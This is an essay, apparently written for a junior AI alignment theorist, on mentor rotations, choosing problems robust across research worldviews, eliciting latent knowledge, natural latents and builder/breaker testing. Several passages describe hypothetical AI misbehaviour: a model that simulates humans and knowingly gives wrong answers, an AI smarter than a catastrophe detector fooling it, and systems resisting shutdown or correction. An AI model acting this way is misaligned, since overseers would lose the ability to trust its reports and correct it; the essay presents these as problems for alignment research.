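Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied life scientists who had a graduate mentor and then a postdoctoral one, using the Academic Family Tree, a crowdsourced database of who trained whom. Their sample had 18,856 combinations of a trainee and two mentors, covering 12,853 trainees, most of them neuroscientists. They measured how similar two researchers' interests were by comparing the wording of their abstracts, leaving out papers the two had written together. They counted a trainee as having stayed in research if that person later trained at least one student or postdoc, which about 60% never did.

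Trainees were more likely to stay if their two mentors worked on dissimilar topics and their own papers resembled the work of both. Liénard and colleagues think these trainees benefited from combining ideas from separate subfields.

The evidence that a trainee should resemble both mentors is weaker than the evidence that the mentors should differ, because it comes from simple comparisons between trainees who stayed and those who left. When Liénard and colleagues modeled all the factors together, similarity to the graduate mentor did not improve predictions, so they dropped it. They kept dissimilarity between the mentors and similarity to the postdoctoral mentor. The final model used only 2,109 of the combinations, because many records were incomplete or too recent. The mentors' records of training people were better predictors than any of the similarity measures. One extra trainee per decade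 for the postdoctoral mentor was associated with 8.9% higher odds of staying.

Mathematics is closer to alignment theory. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, studied 95,502 people who earned doctorates in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry between the end of the Second World War and 2000. They measured success by how many doctoral students each person later supervised. Each extra supervisor multiplied the odds of later having no students by 0.725, which would lower a 60% chance of having none to roughly 52%.

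Wuestman and colleagues then took the 9,296 people who had exactly two supervisors and measured how far apart those supervisors were in the academic family tree. Their scale runs from 0, where one supervisor had trained the other, to 1, where the two had no known common ancestor. Moving from 0 to 1 multiplied the expected number of students by 1.07 among people who reached a position where they could supervise. It also multiplied the odds of having no students by 1.14. They call choosing very different supervisors a high-risk, high-gain strategy and suggest that students who do so have a back-up plan. Both effects are small, and the second is uncertain because the estimate is only about twice its standard error.

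The two studies disagree about whether having different mentors makes a person more or less likely to stay in research, partly because they don't mean the same thing by "different". Liénard and colleagues got their result by comparing texts. When they used distance in the family tree instead, it did not predict who stayed, apart from a tentative sign that trainees did worse when their mentors were very closely related. The other study used the family-tree measure and found that having different mentors did a small harm.

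The samples also differed in career stage and in how people were mentored. Everyone in the life-science sample had reached a postdoc and had worked with their two mentors one after the other. Most people in the sample from mathematics and neighbouring fields had two supervisors for the same thesis, and many may never have wanted an academic job. Satisfying two distant supervisors in one thesis may be harder than learning from them in turn, but neither study tested this. Rotations are sequential, like the life scientists' mentorships, but their subject is closer to mathematics.

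Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, compared trainees' research topics with their mentors' in more than 500,000 pairs across chemistry, neuroscience and physics. Trainees whose topics diverged moderately from their mentor's had more citations than those who stayed very close or went very far. The most successful often began with topics that were a sideline for the mentor and later added their own. The main analyses covered only people with careers of at least 30 years. They therefore exclude anyone who tried to be independent early and had to leave science, which could make independence look safer than it is.

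In *Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training*, Zeng, Bu and colleagues (2026) studied 239,931 mentor-trainee pairs in the biosciences. Trainees who wrote a larger share of their papers with their mentor were more likely to publish in highly cited journals during training, but tended to do so less afterwards. Among those who still published in such journals, trainees whose share was ten percentage points higher published about 4% fewer of these papers a year over the next five years. Trainees who kept some of their topics and co-authors in the first three years after training later published more papers in these journals.

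These results give a theorist reasons both for and against rotating. Someone who works closely with one mentor may look more productive at first than they will be on their own. But a theorist who changes topic every two months loses the continuity that was associated with later success, so they should probably stay with one topic for a while after the rotations end.

All four studies measure careers, and none can show whether a mentor was right. A theorist could combine two mentors' ideas, get a good job and train many students while both mentors were wrong about the hard part. Counting students is an especially poor guide to correctness, because it measures how well a lineage spreads.

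Selection could also explain some of the results, since able students may attract several supervisors more easily. Wuestman and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect is small, because they controlled for how successful the supervisors were. Supervisors' success is a weak measure of the students' own ability, though. None of the studies covered rotations. A person who has two supervisors for a whole doctorate, or moves to a second mentor after finishing a doctorate, gets years to learn how each one thinks. I take these results as mild support for learning from more than one person, but almost no support for switching mentors every two months.

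### Rotations in doctoral programmes

Many biology students in the United States rotate through several laboratories before choosing one. *Doctoral student experiences in biological sciences laboratory rotations* (Maher, Wofford and colleagues, 2019) reports on interviews with 42 of these students at nine well-resourced universities. Most of the programmes required three rotations of seven to ten weeks each.

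Some students' interests changed a great deal after one rotation. One student joined a laboratory that did the kind of science they had always said they would never do. According to one of the students, others rotated first in the laboratory they wanted to join and then stopped caring about the next one.

Time and money caused many of the problems. The head of one laboratory met a student only twice, once for five minutes in a lift. At every university, at least one student spent a rotation in a laboratory that had no permanent place to offer. Students advised newcomers to ask about funding before they started. Several also said that getting on with the group mattered more than the rotation project. That makes sense when choosing where to work for years, but getting on with a group is a bad reason to believe a claim about AI.

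Stanford's computer science department has rules for some of this. Its *First-Year Research Rotation Program* lets a student spend one quarter in each of three groups, with the host and the department each paying half of the student's research assistantship. Hosts from other departments should warn a student in advance if a permanent place is unlikely. At the end of the quarter they should give a clear answer and let any student they don't intend to take concentrate on the next rotation. Students have still wanted more certainty, and the *2021 Stanford CS PhD Student Climate Survey* recommended a list of guaranteed hosts, with an estimate of how many students each wanted to take.

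These programmes exist mainly to match students with advisers, but the theorist also wants to judge the mentor's claim. These aims can conflict, because a student who hopes for a place has a reason to keep quiet about doubts. A theorist should explain at the start that they are comparing several accounts of the hard part and will want to argue. It is useful to learn early if a mentor dislikes this.

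### What MATS and PIBBSS offer in 2026

MATS is an obvious place to look for a first mentor. Its *Autumn 2026* programme runs for ten weeks from 28 September and is divided into streams, each led by one or more mentors with their own research agenda. Applicants can try for as many streams as they like within the tracks that accept them, but matching ends in a single offer, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. Afterwards they can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which about 80% of applicants in recent cohorts received.

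Neither of these MATS pages includes a procedure for changing mentors partway through. Fellows also need their mentors' endorsement for the extension, which gives them a reason not to switch. Two streams are slightly more flexible. In the stream run by Anthropic researchers, fellows get about a week to try out projects before they state their preferences. In ARC's theory stream, some fellows work with more than one mentor, but ARC's mentors share a lineage, so moving between them isn't a rotation in the sense used here.

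PIBBSS brings people from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and economics into AI safety. Its summer 2026 fellowship in London lasted three months and paired each fellow with mentors, according to *PrincInt PIBBSS opportunities*. It is also running a winter fellowship of about three months in Cape Town, from November 2026 to February 2027. The organisers match winter fellows with mentors during the interviews, according to *Apply to the inaugural PIBBSS winter research fellowship*. A theorist could therefore use PIBBSS for one rotation but would have to find the others elsewhere.

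The programmes' dates make it awkward to do several in a row. Applications for the MATS programme that starts in January 2027 closed on 6 September 2026, about three weeks before the autumn MATS programme began, so a fellow who wanted to do both had to apply for the second before working with the first mentor. The PIBBSS winter fellowship begins before the autumn MATS programme ends. Three placements of ten to twelve weeks, with gaps between them, would take most of a year.

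A theorist who already has funding can avoid these problems by approaching mentors directly. They can also use a programme for one rotation and arrange the other two privately. For example, MATS with ARC would cover B, and the theorist would need to find hosts for A and C.

### How rotations go wrong

A theorist can finish the last rotation believing whatever the last mentor believes, because they have just spent two months learning that person's arguments and trying to earn their approval. Suppose their credence in C rises from 0.25 to 0.60 during that rotation. Some of the increase may be real learning, and they need a way to tell how much.

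Before each rotation, junior theorists can write down how far they expect to move towards the mentor's view. If they would expect their credence in a claim to rise by 0.20 under any persuasive mentor, a rise of 0.20 under this one is no evidence for the claim. They can also list the arguments and observations that changed their mind and ask an earlier mentor to reply to them. Then they should wait two weeks before choosing. If their credence in the claim drops back to 0.40 in that time and they haven't heard any new argument, the earlier rise was probably due to spending time around the mentor.

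Two months may also be too short to judge a claim. A newcomer may be able to repeat why Wentworth cares about natural latents but not tell whether a particular theorem supports him. The mentor's approval of the written account shows only that the theorist can state the view. A harder test is to ask the mentor for an objection they take seriously and to write a reply before hearing the mentor's. A theorist who can't produce a sensible reply should leave their credence in the view roughly where it was.

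A junior theorist may be better off with fewer mentors. Two rotations of three months leave about ten weeks of work with each mentor after onboarding, nearly twice as much as three rotations of two months. In the example, the theorist would drop C because it has the lowest credence, unless they already know A or B well enough to judge it without a rotation. A theorist who already has a favourite should be careful not to drop the claim that worries them most.

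Mentors have good reasons to avoid short stays. Suppose a mentor gives each visitor two hours a week for two months, and one visitor in three stays on. The mentor then spends about 52 hours for each person who stays, most of it on people who leave. These figures are illustrative too, but with demands like these a busy researcher might say no, or say yes and then rarely turn up.

The theorist can make the arrangement more attractive to the mentor by bringing their own funding and doing the reading beforehand. They can also choose a problem the mentor already wants someone to try, since even a careful record of failure may save a colleague time. A senior student in the group can answer most everyday questions. Before starting, the theorist and mentor should agree on a weekly meeting, on who may continue the unfinished work, and on whether a longer stay is possible. If the mentor won't commit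 to even an hour a week, the theorist should look for someone else in the same lineage, perhaps one of the mentor's former students.

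## Choosing problems that matter under several worldviews

A theorist could finish three rotations and still not know which of claims A, B and C to believe. They could begin work anyway by choosing a problem that matters under all three, so that the work keeps some value whichever claim is right. The risk is that the problems everyone agrees matter may be the easy ones.

Wentworth (2022), in *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets*, argues for this approach with the example of someone in 1940 who wants to build a solid-state amplifier. Nobody knew the steps, and the first plans failed because of unnoticed assumptions. Wentworth advises drawing up several plans, treating each as a prediction of how things might go, and working on the subproblems where many of them would get stuck, which he calls robust bottlenecks. In 1940 that would have meant building prototypes quickly from odd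 materials, finding ways to see the electric fields inside them, and working out which variables to control when a result was strange. Such work might have drawn attention to high-purity silicon, which turned out to be essential.

Wentworth also argues that a subproblem that blocks every plan people have thought of will probably block plans they haven't thought of. This matters to a theorist who suspects that none of A, B and C is the real hard part. But Wentworth chose his example in hindsight, and one reader who liked the essay found the method a bit vague and wanted more cases.

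### How to search

The theorist can start with the "progress" entry on each five-entry form, ask what a researcher would need to achieve it, and then ask what they would need to get that. Two or three rounds should be enough to turn a slogan into a problem someone could work on.

Under worldview A, a researcher who wants to keep a system aimed at making diamonds has to specify "diamond" in terms the system uses, get the system to pursue it, and make sure the target survives when the system's concepts change. Under worldview B, a method for estimating failures from a network's internals has to identify which internal states lead to a failure. Under worldview C, researchers want to find concepts that people and networks share.

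These needs look more alike once the theorist rewrites them in the form "given this, find that", without any lineage's vocabulary. All three include something like "given a network and a concept that a person uses, find the function of the network's internal state that tracks the concept, even when the person would get it wrong".

The last step is to ask someone from each lineage which project they would start, stop or do differently if they had a solution to the problem next month, and what the solution would have to handle before they relied on it. These questions are better than "Would this be useful?", because most people will politely say yes to that. A former student can answer if the senior researcher is busy. If nobody in a lineage can name a project, the problem should get a low score under that lineage's claim, however relevant it sounds.

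### Translating between an AI's concepts and ours

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) analyses a version of the case of the AI that guards a building, in which the AI is protecting a diamond. It supposes that the AI and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a set of linked variables from which one can calculate how likely each value is given the others. The human's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The AI's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. Translating from the AI's net to the human's is easy in this case, because a program can go through the points, find the diamond, and check which of the human's locations contains it.

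Christiano and his co-authors use "direct translator" for a model that answers questions in this way, and "human simulator" for one that reports what a person watching the video would believe. If the people labelling the training examples make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

When ARC announced this work, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. It said this was closely related to ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of concepts a world model uses. Christiano and his co-authors acknowledged that many researchers had raised similar problems in the previous decade.

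In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) reach a similar question from another direction. They ask when one mind's concepts must be expressible in terms of another's. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, such as measurements of two separate portions of a gas. Each explains the observations with unobserved variables, called latents, and their latents may look completely different. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent L is a function of any latent of Bob's that fully explains how X₁ and X₂ are related.

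She has that guarantee exactly when L is a natural latent, which in precise terms means two things:

- Mediation: someone who knows L learns nothing more about X₂ from seeing X₁. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) × P(X₂ | L).
- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to work out L. In symbols, H(L | X₁) = H(L | X₂) = 0, where H is entropy, a measure of the uncertainty that remains.

The proof is short. Any information that X₁ and X₂ share has to pass through Bob's latent. Alice can work out L from either observation, so L is part of what the observations share, and Bob's latent must determine it. In the other direction, Bob is free to use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, so L has to be a function of each observation separately, which is the redundancy condition. The theorem holds approximately when its conditions do, which matters because few real cases are exact.

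Suppose the supervisor is Alice, the AI is Bob, and "the diamond is in the vault" is a natural latent over observations that both predict equally well. The theorem then implies that some function of the AI's latents gives the right answer about whether the diamond is there.

The theorem shows that a translation exists, but ARC would also need to know how to find one inside a trained network and how to keep training from producing a human simulator. In his 2025 update, Wentworth calls the question of how networks represent their surroundings much more open than his work on physical systems. The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, although they can disagree about other things. A supervisor most needs a translator when the AI can foresee something the supervisor can't, so a version of the theorem in which Bob predicts better than Alice would be a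 good shared problem for B and C.

Natural latents also do not always exist. An exact one requires a quantity that has the same value whether calculated from X₁ or from X₂, and X₁ and X₂ must be independent given that quantity. Temperature comes close to meeting both conditions, but nobody has shown that most of the concepts people care about do.

The case for this problem under A is weaker. The theorem is relevant to Soares's fear that a system's concepts will change abruptly. If the new concepts still explain the same observations and the predictions still match, a natural latent will be a function of the new concepts too. But researchers would have to find the new translation in time, and the system would still need some reason to keep pursuing the target. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, expects an AI's concepts to be alien to people, so he might say that there is no translation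 to find.

The theorist should also check whether ARC still wants this problem solved. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 they would either make significant progress or understand why the problem was hard. ARC has since moved towards estimating how often a model will fail. Those estimates still require a way to decide which outcomes count as catastrophes, so translation may still matter to ARC's researchers, but the theorist can't tell how much from a five-year-old document.

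### Wentworth's case that the problem is everywhere

Wentworth thinks much more of the field is stuck on the same thing. His first example, in the 2023 version of his yearly plan, is interpretability. Researchers often treat a single neuron, or a direction in the network's activity, as the unit that represents a concept, and then find that it responds to several unrelated things. He takes this as a sign that they guessed the units without finding out which ones the network uses.

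Wentworth then turns to embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they act on. Suppose a theorist wants a definition that picks out anything in a low-level physics simulation that copies itself, as a bacterium does. Wentworth thinks roughly 80% of the difficulty is defining what makes one thing a copy of another. Preferences raise a related problem. A person who plants a tree wants the actual tree to be healthy, but "tree" is a variable in that person's model of the world, and nobody has a general way to connect such variables to the things they stand for.

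Wentworth's last case is metaphilosophy, the attempt to find better methods for philosophy. Some researchers, including Wei Dai, see it as the main obstacle because people are so bad at working out what they want. Wentworth guesses that 60–80% of philosophy is finding precise versions of intuitive concepts, which a good theory of abstraction would help with. He admits that he doesn't understand the metaphilosophy view well enough to argue for it as its supporters would.

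This demonstrates the search well but skips the last step. Wentworth describes other people's problems in his own terms, and since every problem involves concepts, almost any of them can look like a problem about abstraction. The overlap with Christiano is more convincing because Christiano wrote his own account of it.

Wentworth proposed a test of his claim in *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets*, arguing that researchers with different agendas should converge on a robust bottleneck as they make progress. In his 2022 update, he reported that he, Christiano and the theorist Scott Garrabrant had converged on roughly the same problem by early that year. He also gave a 40% chance that the whole field would move towards decoding the internal language of neural networks within one or two years. Two years later, Wentworth had largely given up hope that the field would settle on a common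 set of questions and tools.

A 40% forecast that fails is not much of a mistake. But if convergence is evidence that a problem is central, a lack of convergence should be some evidence that it isn't. Wentworth attributes the lack of convergence to the rest of the field choosing easier work. He may be right, but then his claim is compatible with both convergence and its absence, so convergence doesn't test it very well.

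### A second candidate

Corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, may be a shared problem for A and C. Wentworth, who wanted to give an AI human values, used to ignore corrigibility because he thought such an AI would accept correction whenever people wanted it to. He changed his mind after Yudkowsky reversed the argument in conversation. If accepting correction is part of what people value, anyone who wants to specify human values mathematically has to specify corrigibility too. Wentworth notes that this was his own takeaway and perhaps not what Yudkowsky meant.

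Under A, the link is direct, because Soares expects a capable system to resist shutdown whatever its goal is. When MIRI researchers tried to define corrigibility, they found that it conflicted with maximising expected utility. Wentworth considers those attempts weak and suspects they started from the wrong kind of mathematical object. He is also not sure that corrigibility is a single coherent concept. Under B, a definition of corrigibility would probably help less, since ARC would still not know how often a given network will violate it.

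His day-to-day research stayed the same after he changed his mind about corrigibility. He says this is because he had been working on a bottleneck that both targets share. A sceptic could say that his research doesn't depend much on his plans. A theorist who makes the same claim should be able to name a change of plan that would make them drop the problem.

### Comparing the options with numbers

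The theorist with 24 months of funding can give each candidate problem three scores from 0 to 10, one each for how much their work on it would help if A, B or C were right. Each score should account for the chance that the work produces nothing. The scores here are illustrative, and the shared problem is hypothetical. Translation would probably score higher under C than under A.

| Problem | If A is right | If B is right | If C is right | Expected value | Worst case | Largest regret |
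|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to A | 9 | 1 | 2 | 4.45 | 1 | 8 |
| Specific to B | 1 | 9 | 2 | 4.05 | 1 | 8 |
| Shared | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.75 | 4 | 4 |

Expected value is the average score weighted by the theorist's credences. For the shared problem it is 0.40 × 5 + 0.35 × 5 + 0.25 × 4 = 4.75. The worst case is the lowest of a problem's three scores. Regret is the difference between the chosen problem's score and the best score available under whichever claim turns out to be right. If B is right, a theorist who chose the problem specific to A scores 1 instead of 9, a regret of 8.

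The shared problem has the highest expected value, the best worst case and the smallest maximum regret, so a theorist using any of these criteria would pick it. But its lead on expected value is only 0.30, and would disappear if its true scores were about 6% lower than the theorist thinks.

The choice also depends on the credences in A and B being close together. Suppose credence in C stays at 0.25 and credence in A is p, which leaves 0.75 − p for B. The expected value of the problem specific to A is then 9p + (0.75 − p) + 0.5, or 8p + 1.25. The expected value of the shared problem is 4.75 whatever p is, because it scores the same under A and B. The problem specific to A is therefore better than the shared problem when p is above about 0.44. By the same calculation, the problem specific to B is better when p is below about 0.31. The shared problem is the best choice only between those values,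 and the theorist's 0.40 is close to the upper one.

The other two rules don't take credences into account, so they would choose the shared problem even for a theorist who was 95% sure of A. They also choose mediocre work too readily. If the shared problem turned out to be worth only 3 under every claim, its expected value would fall to 3, well below that of the other two problems. Both rules would still choose it, because its worst case would be better than that of either other problem and its largest regret would be 6, compared with 8 for each of the others.

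Expected value is usually the better rule for deciding what would help most, because one junior theorist is a small part of the field and other people are working on other claims. Planning for the worst case makes more sense for personal reasons. For example, someone who would have to leave research after two years without results might reasonably accept a lower expected value for a more reliable outcome.

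### The streetlight argument

The main objection is that problems shared across worldviews tend to be easy. In a December 2024 essay he called a postmortem of the field, Wentworth argued that most alignment researchers work where progress is easy rather than where it is needed. Soares made a similar complaint in 2022 about plans that avoid the hard part.

Wentworth thinks selection shapes which problems the field works on, even if everyone is honest. In his example, Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge for a few months, learns why it is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other so that a judge can spot mistakes. He gets some small but tangible results, feels that he is making progress and stays. He can also attract funding, so over time the field fills with people who chose problems like his.

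A problem that several lineages agree on may leave out the hard part, because a proposal is easier to agree on if it omits whatever they disagree about. A theorist who scores ten candidates and picks the highest is also likely to pick one they have overrated, which is worrying when an error of 6% can change the decision.

One commenter replied by comparing alignment with P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Complexity theorists have proved that several families of techniques cannot settle it, including arguments that treat algorithms as black boxes, so they work on intermediate problems, such as showing that certain calculations need very large circuits. The commenter said that announcing you are trying to solve P versus NP is slightly embarrassing in complexity theory. He thought many alignment researchers had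 tried to solve the whole alignment problem, found they couldn't, and moved to problems that might help them make progress on it.

The comparison with complexity theory supports working on intermediate problems, but complexity theorists have proved that the direct approaches can't work and that a strong enough result about circuits would answer the original question. In alignment, people mostly argue for both kinds of claim informally, so someone who says a shared problem leads to the hard part needs to explain how.

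Another commenter on the postmortem objected to the story about Alice. He thought it was far too confident to say that she had correctly given up, since nobody has proved that eliciting latent knowledge is impossible. The travelling salesman problem is hard in general, but programs can solve restricted versions of it quickly. Similarly, a method that fails in ARC's worst case might still work on the networks people build. He wants newcomers to learn the standard criticisms and then test them on real systems. He cited experiments on debate and on training against harmful behaviour as progress that would not have happened if everyone had accepted the theoretical objections.

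This is good advice for a theorist whose only reason to avoid a problem is that someone senior has called it hopeless. It doesn't fully answer the selection argument, though, because Bob also ran experiments and got results. Working with real systems can also be uninformative. Wentworth and David Lorell spent three to four months trying to build an image editor based on natural latents, partly to get feedback on the theory. The editor didn't work very well, and in the 2024 update Wentworth called the project a major mistake because they had learned so little from it.

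### Telling a shared problem from an evasive one

Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, used to ask colleagues what the most important problem in their field was, and why they weren't working on it. Wentworth recommends a version of this exercise to people starting independent research, because he thinks the most common mistake is to have no model of the main bottlenecks. Hamming counted a problem as important only if someone had a way to attack it, so he excluded problems such as time travel.

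A theorist considering a shared problem can ask Hamming's question, what the most important problem is and why they aren't working on it, once for each worldview. Under worldview A, for instance, the most important problem might be keeping a system's goal fixed while its abilities grow. A theorist who isn't working on that could explain that nobody can yet say what the goal refers to in the system's own terms, and that they are working on this question. Someone from Soares's lineage can check that reason, whereas "it is too hard" suggests evasion.

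The theorist should then write out the steps that lead from solving the problem to progress on the hard part, saying what each step would newly allow someone to do. Phrases such as "this would improve our understanding" usually mean a step is missing. It also helps to imagine that someone has solved everything else. The problem is a bottleneck if the plan would still fail without a solution to it, and at best a convenience if people could easily manage without one.

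The most revealing check is what the shared version left out. Translation is hard for ARC because the AI knows things that its supervisors don't. A theorist could remove that difficulty by training two small networks on the same pictures and matching their concepts. The result might be publishable, useful, and welcome to both lineages. But the two networks would know roughly the same things, so success would be little evidence about the vault. A better version would give one network information that the other lacks, and check whether the translation still reports a tampered camera when nothing in the video shows the tampering.

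A shared problem doesn't have to be easier than the problems it came from. One commenter on *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022) says that Wentworth aimed at human values partly because he thought they were strictly harder than corrigibility, so solving the first would also solve the second. The commenter adds that solving abstraction would solve interpretability, value alignment and several other problems. That is too strong, since even with a perfect translation people would still have to make the system pursue the target. Still, this approach chooses a problem for how much solving it would achieve rather than for how easy it is.

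Very general problems can also obscure important differences between cases. A reader of Wentworth's 2025 update complained that Wentworth jumps from a few examples straight to a general theory. The reader thought natural latents lumped together things that differ in important ways, such as a particular tree and the concept of a tree. If a problem has become so general that nobody can name the next example to try, the theorist should go back to the version that one lineage needs and solve that first.

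### Agreement within one community

Agreement between senior researchers that a problem matters is weaker evidence than it would be if they had formed their views independently. Christiano, Soares and Wentworth read each other's work and argue in the comments on the same posts, and many of their students learned the subject from the same essays. They may share a mistaken assumption, such as that a future AI will contain a tidy model of the world with concepts a person could find and label. A problem based on that assumption would look useful under all three views but could still be worthless.

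Endorsements from several lineages are stronger evidence that a problem is useful when the lineages judge it independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each lineage would endorse a useful problem 80% of the time and a useless one 30% of the time. If the odds start even, three independent endorsements would raise the chance that the problem is useful to about 95%. If the three lineages always agree because they learned from the same sources, their endorsements count as one, and the chance is only about 73%.

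The theorist can get more independent evidence from people who came to the subject another way, such as neuroscientists or interpretability researchers who have never cared about the theory of agents. Experiments also help. Wentworth and Lorell cite 2024 work by Huh and colleagues suggesting that different modern networks largely converge on similar internal representations. This supports the idea that minds can share concepts, and it didn't depend on alignment theorists agreeing. It doesn't show that the convergence will continue once an AI understands things that people don't, so that is a good first question for the outsiders.

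## Testing one lineage's claim

Studying whether an AI's concepts still match ours once it understands more than we do comes close to testing claim C. A lineage test could be a proof, a thought experiment or a training run. A good test could take a claim off the theorist's list, which work on a shared problem rarely does. But a theorist can spend months on a test and then hear from the claim's supporters that the result doesn't matter. Most of the procedure below is meant to prevent that.

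### The steps

Suppose the theorist wants to test A, Soares's claim that a system's abilities will carry over to new domains but its good behaviour will not.

1. State the claim so that it could be wrong. "Alignment won't generalise" is too loose. "A system that learned to accept being stopped will stop accepting it in domains where it later becomes much more capable" could turn out false.
2. Derive something the claim commits its holders to about a system that exists. For example, a model learns to halt on request while writing code, and then gets heavy training in planning. Under A, it should ignore more of the requests it gets while planning. The derivation needs extra premises, such as that the model is capable enough for the effect to show, and the theorist should write these down too.
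3. Pick the cheapest test that could go either way. This may mean checking whether someone has already published the answer, then trying pen and paper, and only then training a model.
4. Ask a member of the lineage to say beforehand, in writing, what each result would mean.
5. Run the test as described, and record any change to the plan before looking at the results.
6. Publish either way, with the predictions attached. A serious attempt to refute a claim that fails is evidence for the claim, and readers can't take it into account if it stays in a drawer.

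People are most likely to skip the fourth step, because it involves asking a busy person for a favour.

### Why the likelihoods come first

Suppose the model keeps halting on request while planning. The theorist thinks this result had a probability of 0.2 if A is right and 0.6 if A is wrong. These numbers are illustrative, as is the starting credence of 0.40. By Bayes' theorem, the new credence in A is

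0.40 × 0.2 / (0.40 × 0.2 + 0.60 × 0.6) = 0.08 / 0.44 ≈ 0.18.

Someone from Soares's lineage now objects that the model was too weak for a sharp left turn, so the result had a probability of 0.5 even if A is right. A's probability is then 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.36), or about 0.36. The two sides agree about what happened in the experiment but disagree about whether it cut A's probability by more than half or barely changed it.

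After the result, the lineage can raise the first probability to 0.5 without losing anything. Raising it beforehand would protect the claim against a bad result, but the lineage would lose most of the credence it could gain from a good one. If the probability is 0.2, a model that stopped obeying would raise credence in A from 0.40 to 0.57. If it is 0.5, the same failure would raise credence only to 0.45. The lineage's members therefore have a reason to give an honest number in advance.

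The choice of number can also change what the theorist works on. Take the previous section's illustrative scores for the three research problems, and assume the result is equally likely under B and C. With the theorist's number, a fall to 0.18 makes the B-specific problem the best choice, and a rise to 0.57 makes the A-specific problem the best. With the lineage's number, the shared problem stays ahead after the bad result, and the good result puts the A-specific problem ahead by only about 0.1 points. If the two sides can't agree on a number, the theorist should probably look for a different test.

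### What a test can look like

The easiest way to test a claim is with a counterexample, a case that meets the claim's conditions but not its conclusion. Wentworth's financial market is one, since it is very hard to exploit but has no single utility function. Stating the claim formally takes longer but leaves less room for argument about what the claim was. ARC's no-coincidence conjecture, described below, is the best example of this in alignment theory.

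A toy model is a system simple enough to understand fully. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) is about networks that learn to add numbers as if on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. Earlier work had found that different training settings can produce different circuits for this task, and that one network can contain several kinds of circuit. According to the paper, networks can share a high-level structure even when their underlying mechanisms differ. This supports claim C at one level of description and weakens it at another, so anyone who uses such a model as a test needs to say beforehand which level counts.

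Historical cases can test claims about research, such as Wentworth's claim about robust bottlenecks. A fairer test than his single example, an amplifier, would use twenty inventions chosen at random. Someone would read only documents that predate each invention and name the bottlenecks, and we would then check whether those were the ones that mattered.

The last form is an experiment on current models, like the one about halting on request. It is usually the most expensive form and the one whose relevance the lineages dispute most.

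### Builder/breaker

In builder/breaker, one side proposes a complete alignment scheme and the other looks for the reason it fails. Christiano and colleagues used it throughout their 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. A round goes like this:

1. The builder proposes a way to train the model.
2. The breaker describes a case in which it might fail, including how the model and the people supervising it reason.
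3. The builder says what training ought to produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes something bad that training could produce instead.
5. The builder can argue that the case is implausible, or ask for more detail until it contradicts itself.

To win, the breaker must show that in some possible case, the model understood a question, gave an unambiguously wrong answer and knew it was wrong. The case doesn't have to be likely. If the breaker wins, the builder needs a new proposal. Otherwise, the breaker has to find a new case.

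The report first proposed training the AI guarding the diamond on questions that people can answer with confidence. The breaker's counterexample was the human simulator, an AI that answers every question by predicting what a person would say.

The builder then had a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label what had really happened. A model that only imitated an observer would miss some of these tricks. The breaker's new counterexample was a model that reasons as well as possible using human concepts. It would check every weakness a person could think of in the camera's software and catch every human trick, but it would still miss one that relied on physics people don't know.

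So the builder proposed AI assistants that teach people the missing science. The breaker answered that training a network may be a much more efficient way to acquire knowledge than explaining it, and that teaching people everything the vault's AI knows could take far more computing power than building the AI did. Finally, the builder proposed searching directly for the set of concepts that would let people predict best, but the breaker said that this set might contain nothing recognisable as a diamond. Ontology identification emerges from this exchange as a central sub-problem.

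In early 2022 ARC invited outsiders to take the builder's role. It received 197 proposals and awarded a total of $274,000, through 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions. None of the proposals became an accepted solution.

These exchanges are good evidence that particular methods fail in the worst case, but much weaker evidence that ARC had found the hard part of alignment. The breaker wins whenever the builder runs out of ideas, even if a solution exists. Breakers also make mistakes. In one of Christiano's own failure stories, an AI simulated the world atom by atom, but he later realised that the simulation would have to include the computer running it. He had to check whether the story still worked if the AI used a less detailed but still unfamiliar model of the world, and it did.

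Benson-Tilsen recommends the game to beginners in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*. He tells them to break five proposals, do something else for a while, then invent one or two of their own and break those too. He thinks people should do this five or ten times as much as they otherwise would. He also wants beginners to start with full proposals for a safe and useful AI, because starting with components won't teach them about what he calls shell games.

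An alignment plan can leave the difficult part unsolved when each component works only if a different component has dealt with it. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example. ARC's plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe also needs a detector that flags catastrophic outputs. Someone who worked only on the estimates could succeed completely without asking what happens if the model is smarter than the detector and fools it. A breaker who looks at the whole plan will ask about the detector in the first round. ARC says openly that this is a separate problem and that it has an approach in mind. Other researchers are less open about such gaps in their plans.

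Benson-Tilsen adds that after a proposal fails, the breaker should generalise boldly, to something like "no proposal can work unless it does X", and then try to refute that. A junior theorist who does this a few times will have their own claim about the hard part and some practice attacking it.

### ARC's no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) bet that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation is too vague to prove or refute. Researchers disagree about this intuition, and it is hard to argue about. ARC's paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* therefore tries to state part of it mathematically. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's suggestion that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

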